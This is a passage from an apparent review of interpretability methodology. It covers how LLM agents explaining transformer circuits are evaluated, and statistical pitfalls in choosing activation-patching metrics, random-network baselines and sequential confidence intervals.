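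Another language model, GPT-5, graded the agent's explanations by matching each one to a description in the original paper. An explanation counted as correct if GPT-5 matched it to the description of the right group. This test is coarse, since the greater-than circuit has only two groups and a random match would be right about half the time.

The agent came fairly close to the published explanations, but so did a simpler system in which Claude received a fixed set of results and answered in one go. If the grades measured research skill, the agent should have scored higher because it could design experiments. Haklay and colleagues found several reasons to distrust the grades.

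**The published explanation may be wrong.** Tigges and colleagues labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head. The agent's experiments did not consistently support this, so Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. An agent graded against the published label could lose marks for reporting this accurately.

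**The model may remember the paper.** When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the indirect object circuit without running any experiments, it listed the heads by number and described their roles. The list was nearly right, but it had five duplicate-token heads instead of the published three. During the experiments, Claude never mentioned recognising the task and usually avoided the paper's terms, so its answers alone would not have revealed that it might be relying on memory.

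The model's proposed algorithm may be a guess. For a task about which object is in which box, Claude could propose an algorithm similar to the published one without being given any data.

To find out how much the agent relied on memory, the researchers mixed the experimental results with shuffled ones. Accuracy on the indirect object circuit changed little until shuffled results made up about 70% of the mixture, then fell sharply. The agent was therefore not just reciting what it remembered. But it could have used the results only to recognise which of the remembered roles a head plays, which shuffling would also disrupt, so the test doesn't show whether the agent could have explained an unfamiliar circuit.

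### Swapping heads

Haklay and colleagues propose a way to judge the agent's groups of heads without a published answer. If two heads have the same function, swapping their weights should barely change the model's predictions. For each pair of heads, they swap the QK weights and the OV weights separately, then average the two changes in predictions to get a distance between the heads.

A silhouette score then measures how well a grouping fits these distances. For each head, the score is (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*), where *a* is the head's average distance to the other heads in its group and *b* is its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. With *a* = 0.20 and *b* = 0.25, the score is 0.2. The maximum is 1, and a negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own.

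| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | Agent, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The agent's groups were better than random ones but usually worse than the published ones. On four of the five circuits, groupings with higher scores tended to agree more with the published groups. The exception was the circuit in Pythia-160M, the model with the doubtful previous-token head, so either the measure or the published grouping could be wrong.

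The method tests only whether the right heads are grouped together, so an agent could group them perfectly and still describe them wrongly. Two heads that hardly affect the output would also look interchangeable, even if they do different things. Haklay and colleagues present the measure as a proof of concept that solves only some of the problems they found.

### Circuits that no paper describes

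Another solution is to use circuits that the agent cannot have read about. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) assembled 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow known programs, such as counting or sorting. Because the programs are known, the role of each of the 163 components is also known. They left out the indirect object task to avoid memorised answers.

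Their agent, HyVE, observes a component, forms a hypothesis and tests it by intervention, with up to three attempts. Khan and colleagues ran it with four language models, and then tried three of them on a ten-component addition circuit in Llama-3-8B:

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right role category, out of five | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
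| Quality of role descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Right description of the task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |
| Llama components explained correctly | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | Not tested |

Choosing the right category is easier than it looks, since always picking the most common one would score 44%. Gemini gave the best explanations of the small transformers but failed on Llama, where it often treated a signal that correlated with the answer as a cause of it. Good results on small, tidy circuits may therefore not carry over to an ordinary language model.

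Most failures came at the testing stage. In a sample that Khan and colleagues graded by hand, the three stronger models nearly always based their hypotheses on what they had observed. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, but its code often crashed. Claude's code ran reliably but tested the hypotheses less thoroughly.

Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general programming agent, without HyVE's fixed steps. It described the task correctly 77% of the time, as often as HyVE did, but it intervened on the model in only 15 cases. In 12 others it relied on observation, and in the remaining four it used only the example inputs and outputs, without loading the model. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that an agent has tested anything, even when the agent cannot have remembered the answer.

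Agents built on newer models show a similar gap between observation and causal effect, though for single features rather than circuits. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) asked ten agents to find the feature for a concept, such as Portuguese text, among 131,072 features of the model Gemma-2-9B-IT. They graded each feature by its measured behaviour, so an agent did not have to choose the same one as the experts. The best agent scored 92.9 for choosing features that respond only to the concept, close to the experts' 98.9. When the features were used to steer the model's writing towards the concept, the best agent scored 31.5 and the experts 57.8. Agents often misread their own measurements. But the steering comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because their tools could measure a feature's activation but not steer with it, and some of the experts' features came from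 a public list of features already used for steering.

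## Choosing a metric by trial and error

ACDC and its successors require the user to choose a metric before the search starts. A researcher exploring a model by hand can try one metric after another until a few heads stand out. The resulting finding can be false even if every metric was sensible and the researcher describes the final one accurately, because with enough heads and metrics, some combination will look striking by chance.

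### 43 hits from nothing

Suppose a researcher suspects that GPT-2 small has heads with a particular role and has thought of six scores that might identify them. A head counts as a hit if it exceeds a threshold that heads without the role exceed 5% of the time. If no head has the role, the expected number of false hits is

144 heads · 6 scores · 0.05 ≈ 43

If the six scores are independent and a head has a 5% chance of passing each one, its chance of passing at least one is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. We would then expect about 38 of the 144 heads to pass at least one score.

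Scores designed for the same role are usually correlated. Correlation leaves the expected number of hits at 43, since each of the 864 tests still has a 5% chance of a false hit, but it concentrates the hits on fewer heads:

| | Six independent scores | Six scores that always agree |
|---|---|---|
| Expected false hits | 43 | 43 |
| Chance that a given head passes at least one | 26% | 5% |
| Expected number of heads with a hit | 38 | 7 |

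Real scores fall in between. Correlated scores produce fewer false candidates, but those candidates look more convincing. A head that passes all six tests seems to have six pieces of evidence behind it, but it may have only one.

Each score alone picks out about seven heads. A researcher who chooses a score because its heads sit in neighbouring layers, or attend to something easy to name, will produce a tidy figure without having found anything.

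### Forking paths

Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that even a single test can have this problem if the researcher would have chosen a different test for different data. In one of their examples from psychology, two studies published in the same journal in the same year looked for effects of the menstrual cycle on women's behaviour. One compared days 6–14 with all other days, and the other compared days 7–14 with days 17–25. Both found a statistically significant result. Each choice of days was defensible, but a 5% error rate assumes that the choice did not depend on the data.

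A circuit researcher can do the same. She sees a head attend to a name, so she measures how strongly the head copies names. She would have measured something else, with equally good reasons, if the head had attended to the verb. Because she runs only one test, she doesn't feel that she has searched for a metric.

Gelman and Loken note that multiple comparisons matter much less with large samples and precise measurements. Sampling noise is therefore less of a problem in circuit analysis than in psychology, because a researcher can nearly eliminate it by running GPT-2 small on 100,000 prompts. But more prompts don't remove accidents in the weights. Among 144 heads, a few may resemble almost any role, and they will still resemble it on every new prompt. The 5% in the example should therefore refer to heads in a network that lacks the mechanism, and more prompts can't provide that comparison.

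*Explanation Multiplicity* ran 15,840 combinations of settings from published software on the indirect object task, varying the search method, ablation, corrupted prompts, metric and other choices. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the study's threshold. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers were responsible and how many components were involved. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1%) attributed the behaviour to many components concentrated in early layers, and the second most common (28.5%) to a few components in late layers.

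The metric mattered more than any other single choice. Holding it fixed reduced disagreement to 59.4%, while holding the ablation fixed left it at 70.1%. The threshold also discarded 0.3% of the combinations under one metric and 77.9% under another. Some of the disagreement reflects circuit size, but 27.1% of pairs still disagreed when the study compared only circuits of equal size and left size out of the statements. The study gives every combination equal weight, so these figures are not the rate at which two actual researchers would disagree.

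### How the metric changed what patching found

An earlier study had concluded that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly at the last token of the subject, such as the end of "The Eiffel Tower". In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda tested this with 145 pairs of prompts. They corrupted the subject, restored the original MLP outputs at one token position at a time, and added up the effects over all layers. The table shows the total for the last subject token divided by the total for the middle ones:

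| How they corrupted the subject | Measured by probability | Measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced it with a similar subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Added random noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When the subject is replaced with a similar one, the last token looks either more than four times as important as the middle ones or only slightly more important, depending on the metric. When noise is used instead, changing the metric reverses the order. Heimersheim and Nanda give one likely reason in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Probability exaggerates effects near the point where an answer starts to dominate and shrinks the others, which makes plots too sharp.

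Other choices also sharpened the plots. Noise made the peak in the middle layers two to five times as high as replacement did. Restoring five neighbouring layers together gave a peak 1.75 times the sum of their separate effects. The original study had used probability as its metric, along with noise and groups of layers. Zhang and Nanda do not call its results illusory, since layers may really work together. But someone adjusting the method to get a clear peak could easily have ended up with the same settings.

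### How a metric misleads

Some metrics, such as probability, saturate. If only two answers are possible, raising the logit difference from 0 to 4 takes the probability of the right answer from 50% to 98%, but raising it from 4 to 8 adds less than two percentage points. A component responsible for the second increase would seem nearly useless if measured by probability.

The same thing can happen at the bottom of the scale. In the indirect object task, Zhang and Nanda copied the output of one head at a time from the clean run into a corrupted run, where the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which put the lower cutoff at −0.027. Head 11.10, one of the two negative name movers, scored −0.022 and went undetected. The logit difference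 has no such floor, and it detected both negative name movers. With a stronger corruption, the right name's starting probability was 0.0005, and the probability metric detected neither.

When several components each contribute part of the answer, accuracy can also mislead by attributing the whole effect to the one that happens to push the answer into first place.

A metric can also improve because of a side effect. In an invented example, the right answer has a logit of 12 and the wrong one 16 on the corrupted prompt, and these values are reversed on the clean prompt. A patch that only disrupts the model might leave both at 9. The logit difference then rises from −4 to 0, halfway to its clean value of 4, so the patch appears to restore half of the behaviour without supplying any information about the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of this and recommend checking each logit separately,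 which here would show that the right answer's logit fell from 12 to 9 instead of rising towards its clean value of 16. The token-loss difference had a similar flaw, since it rose when ablation damaged a model's general knowledge of language.

The effects of opposing heads may cancel. If four heads each add 1 to the logit difference and two heads each subtract 1, the total is 2. A circuit with just two of the helpful heads also scores 2, so it appears to recover the full effect with a third of the heads. KL divergence discourages a search from dropping every negative head, but it would not detect an exact cancellation like this one. It also responds to changes in the output that are unrelated to the task.

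Sometimes a metric works only on the inputs the researcher used to choose it. Zhang and Nanda missed most of the three name movers when they corrupted the second mention of the subject. When they corrupted the first two names instead, nearly every combination of metric and corruption found all three.

Results also depend on the strength of the test. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, compared a small network that recognises handwritten digits with simplified versions of it. One version, which kept half of the units in a hidden layer, agreed with the original 99% of the time when the test swapped about 10% of the internal values with those from another image, but only 69% of the time when it swapped half. In another comparison, three agreement metrics gave similar results under mild swapping, but under heavy swapping two of them gave 0.67 and 0.58 for the same network.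 A researcher who compared the metrics only under mild swapping would conclude that the choice didn't matter.

Finally, a metric may depend on assumptions about the algorithm being tested. Restricted loss keeps only the frequencies in the circular account of modular addition, so it could not distinguish the Clock from the Pizza. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest that researchers sometimes use an internal quantity as the metric, such as a name mover's attention to the indirect object. This is a good way to find out what controls the head, but it assumes that the head's role is already known. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), heads with readable attention patterns are often dispensable, and critical heads may do something opaque.

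### In defence of trial and error

Nobody could have specified the right score for an induction head before seeing one. Elhage and colleagues tried several formulas for copying, and other researchers then found induction heads in models the first team had not studied. Gelman and Loken defend this way of working, writing that their own most important hypotheses came from looking at data and that they do not want "demands of statistical purity" to constrain research. They object to presenting the result of exploration as though it were the result of a test.

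Heimersheim and Nanda make the same distinction for patching. In exploratory work, a researcher patches components one at a time, using prompts that differ in one narrow respect. In confirmatory work, she patches everything outside the proposed circuit at once, using prompts that vary everything the hypothesis mentions. They think the choice of metric matters more in exploratory work, where the metric has to capture partial contributions from many components, than in confirmatory work, where all reasonable metrics should agree on whether the circuit works.

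A second test can remove most chance findings. If a researcher retests the 43 false hits and each again has a 5% chance of passing, about two will survive. This assumes that the cause of the first result does not carry over to the second test:

- New prompts remove errors that came from the first sample of prompts.
- A model trained from a different random starting point also removes accidents in the weights. Head numbers change between training runs, so the researcher has to predict that some head will have the role, and what ablating it will do.
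- Neither helps with a biased metric. If general damage raises the score, it will do so again on new prompts and in a new model.

### Fixing the metric and holding out data

The simplest safeguard is to write down the metric and the passing score before the final test. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small transformers, argues that this prevents anyone from quietly weakening a claim that misses its target. It credits fixed targets with three of its most useful results. One was that a fast gradient-based estimate of patching effects correlated negatively with the measured effects near the end of training.

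Committing to a metric in advance reduces flexibility. It doesn't make a poor metric better, and the plan can also overlook a confounding factor. *Explanation Multiplicity* had a registered plan, with abstracts written in advance for both possible outcomes. One planned comparison suggested that the circuits gave less consistent statements than random circuits did, with 73% of pairs disagreeing compared with 68%. But among circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs disagreed, compared with 42% for random circuits. The random circuits had looked consistent in the first comparison because those with many edges touch every component and so all yield the same statement.

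Committing to a choice in advance also means little when the data are already familiar, as Gelman and Loken point out about election data that many others have studied. The same is true of the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, because anyone who fixes a metric for it today already knows roughly what the result will be.

Holding out data avoids part of this problem. Gelman and Loken describe a team of psychologists who found a large, significant relationship between political attitudes and a perceptual judgement. The team repeated the experiment with a fixed plan instead of publishing the result. The first result implied a more than 99% chance that the repeat would be significant, but the repeat's p-value was 0.59.

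New prompts are easy to produce in circuit analysis, but new models can be hard to obtain because few developers release several training runs of the same design. Held-out prompts from the same templates also share those templates' peculiarities. A held-out set works only once, because a researcher who revises the metric after seeing the result has used that set to choose the metric.

### Random heads and untrained networks

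In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis, which tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, found parts of its brain that appeared to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports similar results from a language model with random weights. Some of the model's activations correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on them predicted the review's sentiment better than chance.

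The paper proposes running the whole analysis on randomised networks as well as the trained one. With *B* such networks, the p-value is

*p* = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high) / (*B* + 1)

With 20 networks, the lowest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048. Applied to classifiers that read information from a model's activations, the test changed several conclusions:

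- **Film reviews.** Every layer of the language model BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than 100 randomised copies.
- **Parts of speech.** Only the middle layers did significantly better than the randomised copies. Much of the information is already present in the vectors for individual words.
- **Locations of places.** In Pythia-160M, the vectors for place names already explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. The trained model's later layers still clearly outperformed random ones.

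Randomising weights takes little compute because it needs no training, but correcting for many comparisons can require many more random networks. The standard Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, and with 864 tests, reaching that threshold takes at least 17,279 random networks. A method that needs far fewer is to record only the highest score in each random network, across all heads and all six metrics, and compare the trained model's highest score with those. Twenty networks are then enough again, provided the six metrics share a common scale.

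An untrained network is a weak baseline for a metric that depends on giving the right answer, because it cannot do the task. Random heads from the same layers of the trained model are a stricter baseline, which Crosbie and Shutova used in their few-shot ablations. If some of those random heads happen to matter for the task, they can make a real effect look smaller.

Passing either comparison rules out chance, but it doesn't single out an explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a simple example. Two components, A and B, each copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. Keeping only A, only B or both reproduces the output for every input, so the three circuits are equally faithful, and more data from this intervention wouldn't distinguish them. Choosing the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between A and B. A researcher can break the tie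 with a different intervention, setting A to 1 when the input is 0. The model then outputs 1, while a circuit containing only B predicts 0.

### Checking results while an experiment runs

Researchers often check a score after 100 prompts, then after 500, and stop when the result seems clear. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value when the sample size is chosen in advance. Each extra check adds another chance to stop on a result that seems clear only by luck, so the chance of missing the true value can rise above 5%.

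Asiaee replaces the interval with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that has at least a 95% chance of containing the true value at every sample size simultaneously. The researcher first states which prompts and interventions the claim covers and chooses a score between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, the interval after *n* prompts extends on each side of the average by

√( ln(2/*δₙ*) / (2*n*) ), where *δₙ* = 6*δ* / (π²*n*²)

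Here *δ* is the total error rate, such as 0.05, and *δₙ* is the part allotted to the *n*th look. These parts add up to *δ* however long the experiment continues. After 2,000 prompts the margin is about 0.070, compared with 0.030 for a comparable interval with a sample size fixed in advance, so being able to look at any time more than doubles it.

A second version recovers most of this loss when scores vary little. For each possible value of the true average, it simulates a series of bets that would be fair if that value were correct. Fair bets have at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting stake by 20, so the method excludes any value whose bets reach that multiple. In tests on indirect object circuits in GPT-2 small, this reduced the margin after 2,000 prompts to about 0.005. Showing that a 13-head circuit restored more than 95% of the clean behaviour took 357 prompts, whereas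 2,000 were not enough with the simpler version.

The method also lets a researcher concentrate on interventions that have caused failures, then reweight the results so that the average still describes the original mixture of interventions. In the digit network, this adaptive sampling needed more tests than ordinary sampling. Confirming that one simplified version was good enough took a median of 3,800 tests with adaptive sampling and 1,217 with ordinary sampling. Showing that another version was inadequate took 118 with adaptive sampling and 88 with ordinary sampling.

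For scans over many heads, Asiaee recommends Bonferroni or a similar correction, which is less demanding here than with random networks. If the sample size is fixed in advance, correcting for 864 comparisons requires just under three times as many prompts to keep the same margin. Researchers who test thousands of learned features can instead limit the expected share of false discoveries. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) does this by comparing each feature with a synthetic "knockoff", and reports 129 discoveries at a 10% limit. The test concerns how features relate to labelled data, so even a correctly identified feature may have no effect on the model's output.

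These methods give a precise value for the chosen metric but, as Asiaee acknowledges, that metric may be the wrong one. For example, three name movers alone restored 96.4% of the behaviour, almost as much as the 13-head circuit, which restored 97.2%. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that restoring a single cross-section of a circuit can be enough, because a head restored from the clean run has already received clean information from all earlier layers. A certified score above 95% therefore provides no evidence about the heads that direct the name movers' attention. The score is also capped at 100%, which would hide the kind of overshoot that Miller and colleagues found in the published circuit.

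### Several metrics and a predicted failure

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing many metrics for every patching experiment and keeping them in one table, with a row for each experiment and a column for each metric. Once the model has run, the extra metrics take little compute. At least one metric should be continuous and roughly linear in the logits. When the metrics give conflicting results, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most.

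Using more metrics creates more chances of a false hit, the error in the 144-head example, but reporting all six columns lets readers see when a head passed one test and failed five. They couldn't tell this from the best column alone.

Agreement between metrics is weaker evidence when they share a flaw. Probability and log probability both saturate, so using both adds little to using one. Metrics computed from the same patch are also all limited to the information that patch reveals, so changing the metric cannot recover what the patch missed. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) analyses a family of simple mathematical hypotheses about how components interact. When the connections between components were linear apart from a constant, patching one component at a time could not detect 30% of the ways the hypotheses could vary with two components, and 71% with five.

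Predicting a model's failure tests the explanation more directly. Wang and colleagues predicted that repeated names would confuse GPT-2 small, and Gurnee and colleagues predicted that "@@" would disrupt character counting in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A metric that only happened to give a clean picture would be unlikely to lead to such predictions.

The hypothesis has to be specific enough to be proved wrong. A list of important heads isn't, because it doesn't predict which sentence will cause an error. A correct prediction may also fit a rival hypothesis, as it did with the coset interventions, so the researcher should also write down in advance what the rival hypothesis would predict.
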